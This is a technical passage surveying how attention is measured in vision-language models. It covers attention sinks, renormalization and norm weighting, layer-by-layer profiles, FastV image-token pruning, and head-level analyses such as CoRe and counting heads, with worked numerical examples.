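The *COOCo* study uses this treatment for the language model in LLaVA-OneVision. It averages the attention weights over heads in each layer, sets the weights on the first token to zero, divides each row by its new sum, and then averages over layers. For generated tokens, it uses only the newest token's row at each step. Any such calculation has to leave out the first token's own row, because under a causal mask the first token attends only to itself, which leaves no other weights to renormalize.

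The image's share of attention depends on whether we average the heads before or after dropping the first token. Suppose one head gives 0.90 to the first token and 0.08 to the image, and another gives 0.10 and 0.18. If we average the heads first, the image receives 0.13 out of the remaining 0.50, or 26%. If we drop the first token and renormalize each head before averaging, the image receives 80% in the first head and 20% in the second, for a mean of 50%. The second method gives a nearly inactive head as much influence as an active one. The *COOCo* study avoids this problem across heads but not across layers, because it renormalizes each layer before averaging the layers.

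Renormalizing to exclude the sink can reverse a trend. If the first token, acting as the sink, receives 0.10 of the attention in an early layer and 0.80 in a late one, the image's share might fall from 0.36 to 0.10. After renormalization, the image's share instead rises from 0.40 to 0.50, because it is now measured as a fraction of the attention that doesn't go to the sink.

The renormalized weights are also what the softmax would produce if the first token were missing and all other scores stayed the same. But Xiao and colleagues' perplexity results show that a model can fail without its initial tokens, so these weights don't describe how a working model would behave without its sink. *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020), a survey of research on BERT, warns against drawing conclusions from only the attention between words if attention to special tokens affects the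 model's predictions.

Subtracting an average doesn't require identifying the sinks. For each layer of the image encoder, the *COOCo* study averages the attention maps over the dataset, subtracts that average from each picture's map, and sets negative values to zero. It includes only images of 640 by 640 pixels, which make up 86% of the dataset, because maps of different sizes wouldn't line up.

This treatment removes real preferences as well as sinks. If a model always gives the image 0.60 of its attention, the image scores zero for every input. The results also aren't shares of attention, because the differences in each row sum to 0 before negative values are set to zero, and afterwards their total depends on how unusual the input is. In the example, only the image's 0.03 would remain, and readers could mistake this for evidence that the head attends only to the image.

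### Weighting by the length of the value vector

Kobayashi and colleagues measured what each token adds to a head's output, using the length, or norm, of its weighted value vector. For attending token *i* and attended token *j*, this is:

$$N_{ij} = \lVert \alpha_{ij}\, v_j W_O \rVert = \alpha_{ij}\,\lVert v_j W_O \rVert$$

Here $W_O$ is the head's part of the output matrix. To get a category's norm-weighted share, we can add up $N_{ij}$ over its tokens and divide by the total over all tokens:

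$$P_C = \frac{\sum_{j \in C} N_{ij}}{\sum_{j} N_{ij}}$$

Rogers and colleagues report that this measure reduced the attention assigned to BERT's special tokens, which fits the no-op explanation. Barbero and colleagues give a similar example from Gemma 7B, where one head responds when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start token. The start token has the shortest value vector, and the apostrophe has the longest.

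Norm weighting falls between two of the other treatments. If the first token's vector is as long as the others, the shares are the same as those with the sink as its own category. If its length is zero, they are the same as after dropping and renormalizing. In the 640-token example, let *r* be the length of the first token's vector divided by the length of the others. The image's share is then:

$$P_{\text{image}} = \frac{0.24}{0.50\,r + 0.50}$$

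The image contributes more than the first token whenever *r* is below 0.48. This treatment bases the size of the correction on the model's vectors, rather than on a choice between counting the sink fully and ignoring it.

However, lengths ignore direction. Two value vectors of equal length that point in opposite directions cancel out, but the formula adds their lengths. This matters most for large categories. If 576 image tokens had equal weights and vectors of equal length in unrelated directions, the length of their sum would be about a 24th of the sum of their lengths. In the example, this would reduce the image's total contribution from 0.24 to about 0.01, below the first token's 0.05. Comparing the length of each category's summed vector would account for this cancellation.

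### First tokens that still dominate

Norm weighting may not remove the dominance of the first tokens in a vision-language model. *Phase Diagram of Vision Large Language Models Inference* (Wei, Shi and Inoue, 2024) measured the norm-weighted attention from the last text token in InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5. The first five tokens received far more of this attention than the other tokens in every layer, and the gap grew from the middle layers on. The pattern was almost identical for 50 randomly selected pictures.

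Wei and colleagues describe the sink tokens in one passage as the first tokens and in another as the first visual tokens. These descriptions agree only if the image comes first in the sequence. If it does, the tokens could be sinks because of their position, their visual content or both.

Their result doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding for BERT, because they compared individual tokens. In the 640-token example, the first token has 1,200 times the weight of an average image token. If its vector is a tenth as long, it still contributes 120 times as much. But the whole image contributes almost five times as much as the first token, if we ignore cancellation. Norm weighting can therefore greatly reduce a sink's share and still leave it contributing far more than any other single token.

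Another possibility is that the first tokens in these models don't have short value vectors. To distinguish between the two possibilities, a study would have to report vector lengths separately from attention weights, and give both category totals and figures for individual tokens.

### Matching the treatment to the question

Keeping the sink as its own category shows how a head divides all of its attention and how often it is inactive. Renormalized shares are better for comparing the other categories with one another, such as the image with the instruction. Subtracting an average helps show how attention changes from one input to the next. Norm weighting is better for studying what each category adds to the attending token's vector, but none of the four treatments shows whether that contribution changes the answer.

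A study should report shares with and without the sink, since an image share of 24% with the sink and 48% without it could lead to opposite conclusions about the image. For a single attending token in one head, readers can calculate the share without the sink by dividing the share with it by 1 minus the sink's share. They can't reliably do this with averages. Suppose the sink receives 0.20 and the image 0.40 for one input, and the sink receives 0.80 and the image 0.05 for another. The image's shares without the sink are 0.50 and 0.25, with a mean of 0.375, but converting the average shares gives 0.45.

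## Vision-language models layer by layer

Many newer layer profiles build on a 2024 profile by Chen and colleagues, without giving the attention sink its own category. Chen's team ran LLaVA-1.5-7B on 1,000 image-text pairs from four tasks: captioning photographs, answering questions about pictures, solving college-level exam problems, and choosing actions in driving, household and game scenes. For each output token, they summed the attention to each category of token (system, image, instruction and earlier output) and averaged the results over heads and inputs. They compared the first 2 layers ("shallow") with the other 30 ("deep").

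Image tokens made up 64% of the input on average. In the deep layers, the system prompt received 85% of the attention, and an average system token received 472 times as much as an average image token. Attention was more balanced in the shallow layers, where output tokens tended to attend to earlier output. Even there, image tokens received the least attention per token.

### The 0.21% figure

The same paper reports that image tokens in the deep layers receive an average score of only 0.21% of the system prompt's. This ratio, equal to 1/472, compares one average image token with one average system token, so it is not the image's share of attention.

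If we assume 35 system tokens alongside LLaVA-1.5's 576 image tokens, the image's share is:

$$S_{\text{image}} = \frac{0.85}{472} \times \frac{576}{35} \approx 0.030$$

The image therefore receives about 3% of the deep-layer attention, some 14 times as much as the misreading implies. Its share would be 3.5% with 30 system tokens and 2.6% with 40. The remaining 12% goes to the instruction and the earlier output. Because the image makes up 64% of the input, its relative attention is about 0.05, so the imbalance is still very large.

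In the shallow layers, the per-token figure is 50% instead of 0.21%. With the same token counts, the image as a whole would receive about eight times as much attention as the system prompt. The system prompt's share could be at most 11%, compared with 85% in the deep layers.

The sink could account for much of this change. If the first token alone received 0.80 of the deep-layer attention, the image's share of the remaining attention would be roughly 0.03/0.20, or 15%.

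### Removing half of the image

Chen and colleagues reasoned that a model could do without many image tokens in layers that hardly attend to them. Their method, FastV, requires no retraining. It runs the first *K* layers as usual, ranks the image tokens by the average attention they receive from all other tokens, and removes the lowest-ranked *R*% from all later layers.

To estimate the saving, Chen and colleagues count arithmetic operations. For *n* tokens with vectors of length *d* and a feed-forward network of inner size *m*, one layer costs:

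$$4nd^2 + 2n^2d + 2ndm$$

Only the middle term grows with the square of *n*. It is small when the sequence is short compared with *d*, so halving the tokens roughly halves a layer's computation. In a 32-layer model, halving them in 30 layers would reduce computation by about 47%. The reduction is slightly smaller in practice because the text tokens are kept. The reported figure is 45% for both the 7B and 13B models.

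The table gives the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Nocaps and Flickr30k are captioning tasks, scored by similarity to human-written captions. A-OKVQA and MMMU are multiple-choice tests, scored by accuracy.

| Image tokens removed | Chosen by | Nocaps | Flickr30k | A-OKVQA | MMMU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.8 | 67.9 | 76.7 | 34.8 | 69.8 |
| 50% after layer 2 | Attention | 99.7 | 67.5 | 77.0 | 34.4 | 69.7 |
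| 75% after layer 2 | Attention | 94.6 | 63.6 | 75.5 | 34.8 | 67.1 |
| 90% after layer 2 | Attention | 72.1 | 43.7 | 70.1 | 35.0 | 55.2 |
| 50% before layer 1 | Chance | 100.9 | 65.5 | 75.3 | 34.3 | 69.0 |
| 90% before layer 1 | Chance | 7.0 | 53.2 | 66.8 | 34.7 | 40.4 |

Removing half of the image tokens after layer 2 barely lowers scores on these tasks. Removing 90% sharply lowers captioning scores but leaves the MMMU score unchanged, so MMMU provides little evidence about which image tokens this model needs. Including MMMU in the average makes the method look less harmful to captioning than it is.

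The 13B model loses even less. Its average stays at 73.6 with half the tokens removed and falls only to 73.0 with three quarters removed. InstructBLIP, which compresses the image before the language model receives it, loses somewhat more. Removing tokens after layer 2 lowers its score on diagram questions from 45.46 to 43.12, while removing them after layer 5 lowers it to 44.39. Chen and colleagues suggest that InstructBLIP has less redundancy left to remove.

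They also report that the pruned 13B model answers more accurately than the full 7B model and just as fast, at 0.34 seconds per question. But that test removed tokens at random before the first layer, so it doesn't measure the attention-based method. On OCR-VQA, which requires reading text in pictures, removing half of the tokens before the first layer lowered the 13B model's score from 0.55 to 0.49, while removing half after layer 2 left it unchanged.

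### How much the ranking contributes

To test the ranking fairly, Chen and colleagues removed the same number of tokens at the same layer of a retrained LLaVA-1.5-7B, choosing them either by attention or at random. They also trained a version with half as many image tokens, and removed text tokens instead of image tokens. "Failed" means the model produced no valid answers to score.

| Change to the retrained model | Nocaps | Flickr30k | A-OKVQA | MMMU |
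|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.3 | 70.2 | 78.5 | 34.5 |
| Remove half of the image by attention | 100.1 | 70.0 | 78.4 | 34.6 |
| Remove half of the image at random | 99.5 | 68.3 | 78.2 | 34.2 |
| Train with half as many image tokens | 98.5 | 68.5 | 76.8 | 33.5 |
| Apply the method to the system prompt | 89.2 | 64.3 | 69.2 | 33.8 |
| Remove the first half of the system prompt | 17.5 | 27.8 | Failed | Failed |
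| Apply the method to the instruction | 77.3 | 50.1 | 56.5 | 29.5 |

Ranking by attention beats random removal on all four tasks, but by only 0.2 to 1.7 points, and the results have no error bars. Most of FastV's success at this setting therefore comes from redundancy in the image, since keeping almost any half of the tokens works nearly as well. The choice of tokens should matter more when fewer remain, as it did when Wu and colleagues removed 90% of the image tokens from LLaVA-1.5-7B.

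In the text rows, attention share predicts importance poorly. The instruction and the earlier output together receive about 12% of the deep-layer attention, while the system prompt receives 85%. Yet pruning the instruction does more damage than pruning the system prompt the same way. This is unsurprising, because the instruction contains the question and, in A-OKVQA, the answer options.

But removing the first half of the system prompt ruins the model's performance. The ranked version keeps the system tokens that receive the most attention, which probably include the sink. Chen and colleagues connect the result to Xiao and colleagues' finding that language models fail without their initial tokens. The result also suggests that much of the 85% is sink attention.

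### Position bias in the ranking

The ranking may also favour certain parts of the picture, because the causal mask lets more tokens attend to early tokens than to late ones. If every token in the 640-token example attended uniformly, the first image token would receive about 70 times as much attention as the last. Gu and colleagues' correction for the number of rows would reduce the ratio to about three but leave the order unchanged. If the tokens follow the picture row by row from the top, the method would keep the upper half.

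Real heads don't attend uniformly, and those that attend more to nearby tokens would favour the bottom rows of the image, which come just before the question. Ranking by the last prompt token's attention would remove the effect of the mask, but not a head's own bias toward certain positions.

The published scores offer only an indirect check. LLaVA-1.5-13B scored 133.33 on the position questions in MME, a benchmark that scores each skill separately, both with all of its image tokens and with half of them removed. This makes a severe bias at that setting less likely. Recording which positions survive would be a more direct test, as would a comparison with a fixed pattern, such as keeping every second patch.

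### Reading and generating pictures

The 2024 profile describes a model that takes in a picture and produces text. VILA-U, a 7-billion-parameter model, can also generate pictures, one image token at a time. *On the Limits of Token Reduction for Efficient Unified Vision Language Training* compares these two uses of VILA-U, using the same four categories as Chen and colleagues.

When VILA-U processes an image, the image receives about 30% of the attention in the first layer and less than 10% in the middle and late layers, a drop similar to that in LLaVA-1.5. But in VILA-U's deeper layers, the instruction and output together receive more than 80% of the attention, whereas in LLaVA-1.5 the system prompt alone receives 85%.

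The difference may come from the template, the category that contains the sink, or the choice of attending tokens. The formula sums over attending tokens without specifying which ones. If the image comes before the instruction, image tokens can't attend to the instruction or the output, so a sum dominated by image tokens could not reach 80% for those categories. The figures therefore probably reflect mainly attention from text tokens, but the comparison with LLaVA-1.5 is still approximate.

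When VILA-U generates a picture, the image tokens produced so far typically receive 30% to 60% of the attention. Their share stays substantial in the late layers and tends to rise there. In the middle layers, attention concentrates on recent image tokens and a few positions in the prompt. In a smaller VILA-U model with a 3-billion-parameter language model, attention to image tokens also fell during reading and persisted during generation.

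Image tokens can receive a high total share of attention during generation even if each one receives little. If a 64-token prompt precedes 576 generated tokens, uniform attention would give the generated tokens an average share of about 74% over the whole process, so a share of 30% to 60% would be below uniform. Without the token counts, the VILA-U figures support claims only about total attention, not attention per token.

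The same study tried to use both profiles to reduce computation during training. For reading, it used HiMix, an existing method in which text tokens can still attend to image tokens, but image tokens no longer attend to anything. Computation fell by 76%, while accuracy fell from 52.86 to 49.92 on GQA and from 46.05 to 40.88 on SeedBench, two benchmarks of questions about images. The study interprets this as confirmation that the image is redundant in late layers. However, HiMix lets text tokens attend to the original image tokens in every layer, so the result shows that image tokens need little updating, not that text tokens can ignore the image after the early layers.

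For generation, preventing other tokens from attending to image tokens in just one middle layer worsened the picture quality score by 3.52. The study then let image tokens skip some middle layers, passing their vectors on unchanged. The sample pictures looked largely the same, even without retraining. This may be because skipping a layer leaves an image token's vector intact, while a layer without access to other image tokens updates it poorly.

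Retrained versions with three skipped layers scored 12.16, better than the original's 17.45 (lower is better). They also had separate matrices for image and text, and the study attributes the improvement to this separation. Combining the reading and generation methods in one model reduced GQA accuracy to 33.00, compared with 56.00 after ordinary joint training. The combined model reached 47.05 when the two tasks had partly separate image matrices.

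### Scores, weights and totals

*Look on Demand* instead examines whether text still receives more attention once token counts are taken into account. It uses 232 school science questions from ScienceQA, each with a picture and a written hint, and measures attention at the first answer token.

In Qwen3-VL-8B, text tokens have higher average scores than image tokens in every layer, by a factor of about 2.5. These are scores before the softmax, not attention weights. How much more attention one token receives than another depends on the difference between their scores, not the ratio. If every text token scored 5 and every image token scored 2, each text token would receive 20 times as much attention as each image token. With scores of 0.5 and 0.2, which have the same ratio, it would receive only 1.35 times as much.

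The study also adds up the scores in each category to check whether the large number of image tokens caused the result, and text again has the higher total in most layers. But a sum of scores isn't an attention share either. Suppose 600 image tokens score −0.1 each and 20 text tokens score 2 each. The image total is −60 and the text total is 40, but after the softmax the image would receive 79% of the attention. The Qwen figures show that text tokens tend to have higher scores, but not how much attention the image receives.

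The study acknowledges the problem for LLaVA-1.6-7B, where some scores are negative. In its profile for that model, the image receives the most total attention only in the early layers, which is closer to the 2024 profile. Qwen3-VL compresses the image into fewer tokens, which may be one reason text receives more total attention than the image from the first layer.

The image can matter even when it receives less attention than the text. Qwen3-VL answered 92.67% of the questions correctly with the image and the hint, and 68.10% with only the hint. Without the hint, accuracy was 81.90% with the image and 57.33% without it. The image raised accuracy by almost 25 percentage points in both cases, even though text had the higher scores for the same model and questions.

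### Pictures in worked examples

A prompt can contain several pictures, such as when worked examples come before the question. *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?* used four examples, each with a picture, a question and an answer. In the main task, the model had to pick the odd one out by shape or colour, and only the examples showed which to use.

Within the examples, the last token of the prompt gave more attention per text token than per image token in every layer of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In Gemma-3-12B, the layers alternated between favouring text and favouring images. Averaging over Gemma's layers could make attention look balanced even if almost no individual layer is balanced.

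The measure covers only the examples, so the text dominance in Qwen can't come from a sink on the prompt's first token, though it could come from sinks on markers within the examples. The examples also include the answers, and attending to them can help the model's prediction. The result is therefore hard to compare with the 2024 profile, where the text categories included the start of the prompt.

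The pattern across layers also depends on which token is attending. On 50 questions about everyday pictures, the researchers marked the regions that supported each answer, then measured attention from the answer tokens in the examples. In layers 11 to 23 of Gemma-3-12B, attention from these tokens was about 0.02 to 0.05 for the relevant regions and 0.003 to 0.006 for other regions. From layer 30 on, the relevant regions received less attention (0.0015) than the others (0.0032).

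The last token of the prompt gave about 0.0001 of its attention to the example answers and the image regions that support them in layers 10 to 20, rising to about 0.001 from layer 29. Pooling it with the other kind of token would hide the fact that it attended to the examples and their evidence mostly in the late layers, while the other kind attended to relevant parts of the pictures mostly in the middle layers.

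The study argues that models learn the task from the examples in the middle layers but fail to use it later. To test the first claim, the researchers made attention uniform across the image tokens. Accuracy in Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 69.09% to 45.44%, close to the 45.20% it reached without examples. This shows that how attention is distributed within the images matters, but the change isn't described as limited to the middle layers. In Gemma-3-27B, accuracy fell from 78.62% to zero, well below the 48.00% it reached without examples, so the change probably disrupted more than the use of the examples.

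### Video, diagrams and text

Treating all visual tokens as one category can also hide differences, such as those between photographs and drawings. In a study of furniture assembly, Liu and colleagues measured video and diagrams separately in Qwen3-VL-8B. They asked 100 questions about which of four diagrams matched a video clip, and repeated them with a written description after each diagram.

| Attention from the last prompt token | Diagrams only | Diagrams with descriptions | Change |
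|---|---|---|---|
| To diagrams | 8.1% | 3.9% | −52% |
| To video | 5.0% | 3.3% | −34% |

The descriptions average 952 characters, so four of them add about 3,800. If they only diluted attention within a head, diagrams and video would lose the same fraction of their attention. Diagrams lost more, which suggests that the text takes attention mainly from the diagrams it describes. Differences between heads or changes in the diagram vectors could also produce the gap. The video comes first, so the descriptions can't affect its vectors, but every diagram after the first can attend to an earlier description.

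On the full set of matching questions, the descriptions lowered the model's accuracy from 53.1% to 45.0%. Liu and colleagues conclude that the text distracts the model from visual information. But when the model had to put three diagrams in order, descriptions raised its accuracy from 58.5% to 80.0%. The researchers didn't measure attention in that task. If attention to the diagrams fell there too, the model answered better while attending to them less, perhaps because the text supplied the same information in a more usable form.

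These shares are averages over six of the model's 36 layers, including the first and the last. Liu and colleagues report that attention shifted towards text in all six, but the averages don't show how the shares vary from layer to layer. They may also overweight the first layer. If the image received 30% of attention in the first layer and 5% in every other layer, its mean share would be 9.2% over the six layers but 5.7% over all 36.

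### Features that recur

The table compares the layer profiles. Each row uses the study's own measure, so the figures in different rows aren't directly comparable.

| Study | Model and task | Early layers | Deeper layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B, reading | An image token gets half as much as a system token | An image token gets 1/472 as much; image share about 3% |
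| *On the Limits of Token Reduction for Efficient Unified Vision Language Training* | VILA-U, reading | Image share about 30% | Image share under 10% |
| *On the Limits of Token Reduction for Efficient Unified Vision Language Training* | VILA-U, generating | Generated image typically 30–60% | Share remains high and tends to rise |
| *Look on Demand* | LLaVA-1.6-7B, reading | Image has the larger total | Text has the larger total |
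| *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?* | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, worked examples | Text leads per token | Text leads per token |
| *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?* | Gemma-3-12B, worked examples | Lead alternates | Lead alternates |

The best-supported pattern is that attention to the image falls after the early layers. It appears in LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-1.6 and VILA-U, and LLaVA-Mini reports it for four LLaVA models. The worked-example profiles can't test this pattern, because they compare text with images within each layer and don't track the image's share of all attention. Text tokens also commonly receive more attention per token than image tokens, but Gemma-3-12B shows that this isn't true in every layer of every model.

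Where the remaining attention goes varies much more. It goes mostly to the system prompt in LLaVA-1.5 and to the instruction and output in VILA-U. Running one model with and without its system prompt, while counting the first token as a separate category, would help separate the template's effect from the model's. The task also matters, since VILA-U distributes its attention differently when it generates a picture with the same weights.

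## What averaging over heads and attending tokens hides

Most layer profiles of vision-language models average over the heads in each layer, and many also average over attending tokens. Suppose a layer has two heads, one with 90% of its attention on the image and the other with 2%. Their mean image share is 46%, the same as if each head had 46% of its attention on the image, so the two cases look identical in a profile averaged over heads.

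### Telling the heads apart

The table shows four ways in which a layer of 32 heads could divide its attention.

| Image shares of the 32 heads | Mean | Median | Standard deviation | Highest | Heads above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0 | 0.46 | 0 |
| Half at 0.90, half at 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.90 | 16 |
| Evenly spaced from 0.02 to 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.90 | 15 |
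| One at 0.90, the rest at 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 1 |

The first three layers have the same mean and median, and only their standard deviations clearly separate them. A histogram shows that the second layer's heads form two separate groups, while the third layer's heads spread over a continuous range. A box plot works less well here because it would draw the second layer's median at 0.46, where there are no heads. Judging by its mean, the fourth layer gives almost no attention to the picture, and only the highest share shows that one head is an exception.

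A grid with one row per layer and one cell per head shows all the shares for a whole model at once. Sorting the cells in each row by image share makes the layers easier to compare, since the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary.

With hundreds of heads and few inputs, the head with the highest share may rank first partly by chance. Selecting heads on one half of the inputs and reporting their shares on the other half avoids this problem.

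### Heads that attend to the relevant region

A high image share doesn't mean that a head attends to the right part of the image. In *Mechanistic Insights into Functional Sparsity in Multimodal LLMs via CoRe Heads*, Sun, Qiu and colleagues (2026) therefore ranked heads by the share of their attention that goes to the region a question is about, averaged over the question tokens. The region is a box around an object in a photograph, a set of frames in a video, or a page or figure in a long document. Sun and colleagues call the highest-scoring heads context-aware retrieval heads, or CoRe heads.

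They compared these heads with "vision heads", which they chose by total attention from the question to all image tokens. The CoRe heads lie in a few small areas of the layer-by-head grid, while the vision heads spread over much of the middle and late layers.

Ranking heads by image share can give a very different order from ranking them by CoRe score. Suppose an object covers 36 of 576 image tokens. A head that spreads 0.80 of its attention evenly over the image puts 0.05 on the object. Another head puts only 0.10 of its attention on the image, but 0.06 of its total attention falls on the object. The second head has the higher CoRe score, even though the first has eight times its image share.

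But the score doesn't fully separate precision from total attention. If the relevant region covered half of the image, the first head would score 0.40, and the second could score at most 0.10. Dividing the score by the head's total image share would measure precision alone. This matters most for videos, where the relevant frames may make up much of the input.

In Qwen3-VL-4B, the ranking was fairly stable across four datasets of photographs, videos and documents, with rank correlations between datasets of 0.79 to 0.92. About 30 heads were in the top 5% on all four. Other models had different patterns, with the high-scoring heads forming a block in layers 44 to 56 of Qwen3-VL-32B but appearing at nearly every depth in InternVL3.5. A short list of heads therefore describes some models better than others.

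To test whether the heads matter, Sun and colleagues disabled between 5 and 30 of them and ran the models on MMLongBench, a benchmark with long inputs of text and images. Disabling the top 5 reduced accuracy from about 45.3 to 27.0 in Qwen3-VL-4B and from 16.4 to 10.6 in LLaVA-OneVision. With 30 heads disabled, both models scored below 7. Disabling the lowest-ranked heads had little effect, less than disabling random ones.

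These results show that the top heads are important, but not that the relevant region is the best basis for choosing them. The experiment compared only the highest-ranked, lowest-ranked and random heads, so it did not test whether disabling the vision heads would hurt performance as much. Disabling a head also removes its attention to text, which may explain part of the drop in performance.

The CoRe heads also attend to irrelevant tokens. For each head, Sun and colleagues took the 5% of tokens with the most attention and measured their overlap with the relevant region. For the top 15 heads, the overlap was 25.6% in Qwen and 14.4% in LLaVA-OneVision, compared with about 2% for the bottom 15. It took 50 to 100 heads to cover 70% to 80% of the relevant tokens.

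The researchers also used the ranking to speed up prompt processing, by keeping full attention in the CoRe heads and restricting the other heads to a sliding window of nearby tokens. With full attention in 8.7% of heads, Qwen3-VL-8B processed prompts 2.1 times as fast as the unmodified model and scored 65.6 on a set of video tasks, compared with 65.8. With full attention in 1.7% of heads, it scored 62.8. Most heads apparently don't need distant tokens in these tasks. The evidence that the CoRe heads in particular need full attention is weaker, because the researchers varied the number of CoRe heads but not the method of choosing them.

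### Heads that count without looking

*Counting Circuits* instead first measured each head's effect on the answer, then examined its attention. The researchers made 100 pairs of pictures of black dots that differed only in the number of dots, such as three and five. They ran Qwen2.5-VL-7B on one picture while replacing a single head's output with its output for the other picture, and measured how far this moved the model's answer from one number towards the other. Of the 784 heads, 43 (5.5%) passed their threshold for importance.

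To find out what each head contributes, they translated its output into the vocabulary tokens it most resembles. They identified four kinds of head from these tokens, each head's image share, and the parts of the image it attends to.

| Kind of head | Main location | Attention to the image | Apparent role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual grounding | Layer 1 | Mostly on the objects | Extracts colour, boundaries and shape |
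| Cross-modal routing | Layers 18–24 | High | Turns visual information into number concepts |
| Counting aggregation | Late layers | Low | Combines number information from earlier layers |
| Awareness | Layers 23 and 26 | Not part of the definition | Detects that objects exist, or that counting is hard |

Ranking heads by image share would miss the aggregation heads. One of them, head 26 in layer 26, gives the image little attention, but its output closely matches the model's final count. By that depth, earlier heads have already moved the visual information into the attending token's own vector. A separate test of whole layers supports this account. Replacing the image tokens' vectors changed the count mainly before layer 15. After that, replacing the last prompt token's vector had the larger effect, which peaked at layer 23.

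The study also used a training penalty to separate attention to the image from attention to the objects within it. For each attending token, the researchers added up the heads' weights on each image token and rescaled the totals to sum to 1 over the image. The penalty increased with the difference between the result and a target distribution centred on the dots. Because the rescaling removes the image's total share of attention, the penalty depends only on where attention falls within the image.

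Ordinary training on simple synthetic images raised Qwen2.5-VL's counting accuracy on realistic pictures from 73.48% to 79.78%. Adding the penalty raised it further, to 82.34%. On another set of photographs, the penalty raised accuracy from 61.67% to 63.32%. Directing attention to the objects therefore seems to help, though much less than the training.

Because this measure adds up attention across heads before rescaling, a head that puts little of its attention on the image barely affects the result, even if that attention falls on exactly the right parts.

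### Behaviours spread over several heads

Counting involves at least 43 heads, with heads in different layers doing different parts of the task, and no single head's attention map shows the whole process. Sorting heads by their attention can hide this by suggesting that each behaviour belongs to one head, as when BERT's head 8-10 links objects to their verbs.

The true number may be higher, because models can contain backup heads that do the same job. If two heads can each supply the count, disabling either one changes nothing, so a test of one head at a time would label both as unimportant. Testing groups of heads helps, because disabling both removes the information, but there are far too many possible groups to test them all.

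A single head can also serve several behaviours. *Counting Circuits* reports that counting shares more than 33% of its critical heads with tasks that require reasoning. The paper compares the 20 most important heads for each task using Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of heads in both sets by the number in at least one. If the 33% is a Jaccard similarity, the tasks share about half of their top 20 heads, since two sets of 20 with 10 heads in common score 10/30. A label such as "counting head" therefore describes what a head does in one test, which is not necessarily its only function.

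### Labels based on an average over all attending tokens

*Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination* (2025) labels heads by their image share. By default, a head in any layer up to layer 7 is a "perception head" if its image share is at least 0.22. A head from layer 3 onwards is a "reasoning head" if its image share is at most 0.01. The method then multiplies the outputs of perception heads by 1.16 and those of reasoning heads by 1.30, leaving the attention weights unchanged.

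The paper describes the image share as an average over all attending tokens. In the 640-token example, that average mostly reflects the 576 image tokens. The 24 instruction tokens have little effect on it, and the 40 system tokens add nothing. The table shows three invented heads from layer 5, where both labels are possible.

| Head | Image share for image tokens | Image share for instruction tokens | Mean over all 640 tokens | Label |
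|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0 | 0.225 | Perception |
| B | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.120 | None |
| C | 0 | 0.25 | 0.009 | Reasoning |

Head A counts as a perception head even though the question tokens don't attend to the image in that head. Head B gets no label even though the question tokens give 80% of their attention to the image. In head C, they give it 25%, but the method would treat C as a head that attends to text. Averaging the attention from image tokens and from instruction tokens separately would show these differences.

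The method may not average over attending tokens, since the printed formula uses only one. The number of selected heads also varied from token to token, which suggests the method may recompute head labels during generation. If so, image tokens would no longer dominate the ratio, but a head's label would depend on which token is attending.

The method raised accuracy by an average of 4.2 percentage points across three models and five benchmarks. Strengthening each group of heads separately gave less consistent results.

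| Model and benchmark | Unmodified | Perception heads only | Reasoning heads only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ocean-R1, HallusionBench (visual) | 49.41 | 48.15 | 54.37 | 53.64 |
| Kimi-VL, MathVision (mathematics) | 56.24 | 58.54 | 62.84 | 60.54 |
| R1-Onevision, MathVision (mathematics) | 33.54 | 33.90 | 29.63 | 39.12 |

In Ocean-R1, strengthening the reasoning heads improved the score on a visual benchmark, while strengthening the perception heads slightly lowered it. In R1-Onevision, strengthening only the reasoning heads made performance on mathematics worse. The paper attributes such results to interaction between perception and reasoning, but they could also occur if the labels "perception" and "reasoning" don't describe the heads' functions well. Strengthening the same number of random heads in the same layers would help show how much of the gain depends on the labels.

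### Following one answer token by token

An average over the answer's tokens can also hide when a model attends to the image. To study this, Gupta and colleagues designed a task called Fruit-Math, in which the picture and the text are unrelated. Each prompt combines one of about 940 pictures of fruit, in 11 categories, with a randomly chosen arithmetic puzzle. The model must name the fruit and then solve the puzzle, in fixed wording.

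Gupta and colleagues tested LLaVA-OneVision with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters and Qwen2.5-VL with 3 and 7 billion. Because the models' answers differ in wording and length, the fifth token of one answer may correspond to the seventh of another. They therefore used Gemini to label each token by its role, such as the words before the fruit, the fruit's name, the transition to the second task, or the puzzle's answer. They then averaged over tokens with the same role.

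At each step, they averaged attention over all layers and heads, then summed it within each category. From each sum they subtracted that category's mean over all steps and samples, so a value of zero means the category received its average amount of attention, not that it received none.

Attention to the image peaked when the model produced the fruit's name, and attention to the puzzle peaked when it produced the sum. The table shows how attention differs between each answer and the words leading up to it.

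| Model | Image: fruit name minus introduction | Puzzle: answer minus introduction |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | +0.063 | +0.009 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | +0.061 | +0.130 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | +0.048 | +0.095 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +0.030 | +0.075 |

The prompt asks for the fruit first, so these peaks could reflect position. Gupta and colleagues tested this by asking for the sum first, and the peaks swapped places. In questions about charts, where both answers depend on the image, attention to the image rose twice.

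A peak doesn't show that the model used the information well. LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B solved fewer than 4% of the puzzles, and LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B solved about 4%. The timing of a peak is also slightly uncertain. After the model produces "strawberry", that word becomes the next input, and attention to the image stays high for another step.

Attention to the instruction rose at the start and again around the handoff, which is consistent with the model retrieving the second task. The evidence for this is less complete because the reported significance tests show a difference at the handoff for only the two 7-billion-parameter models.

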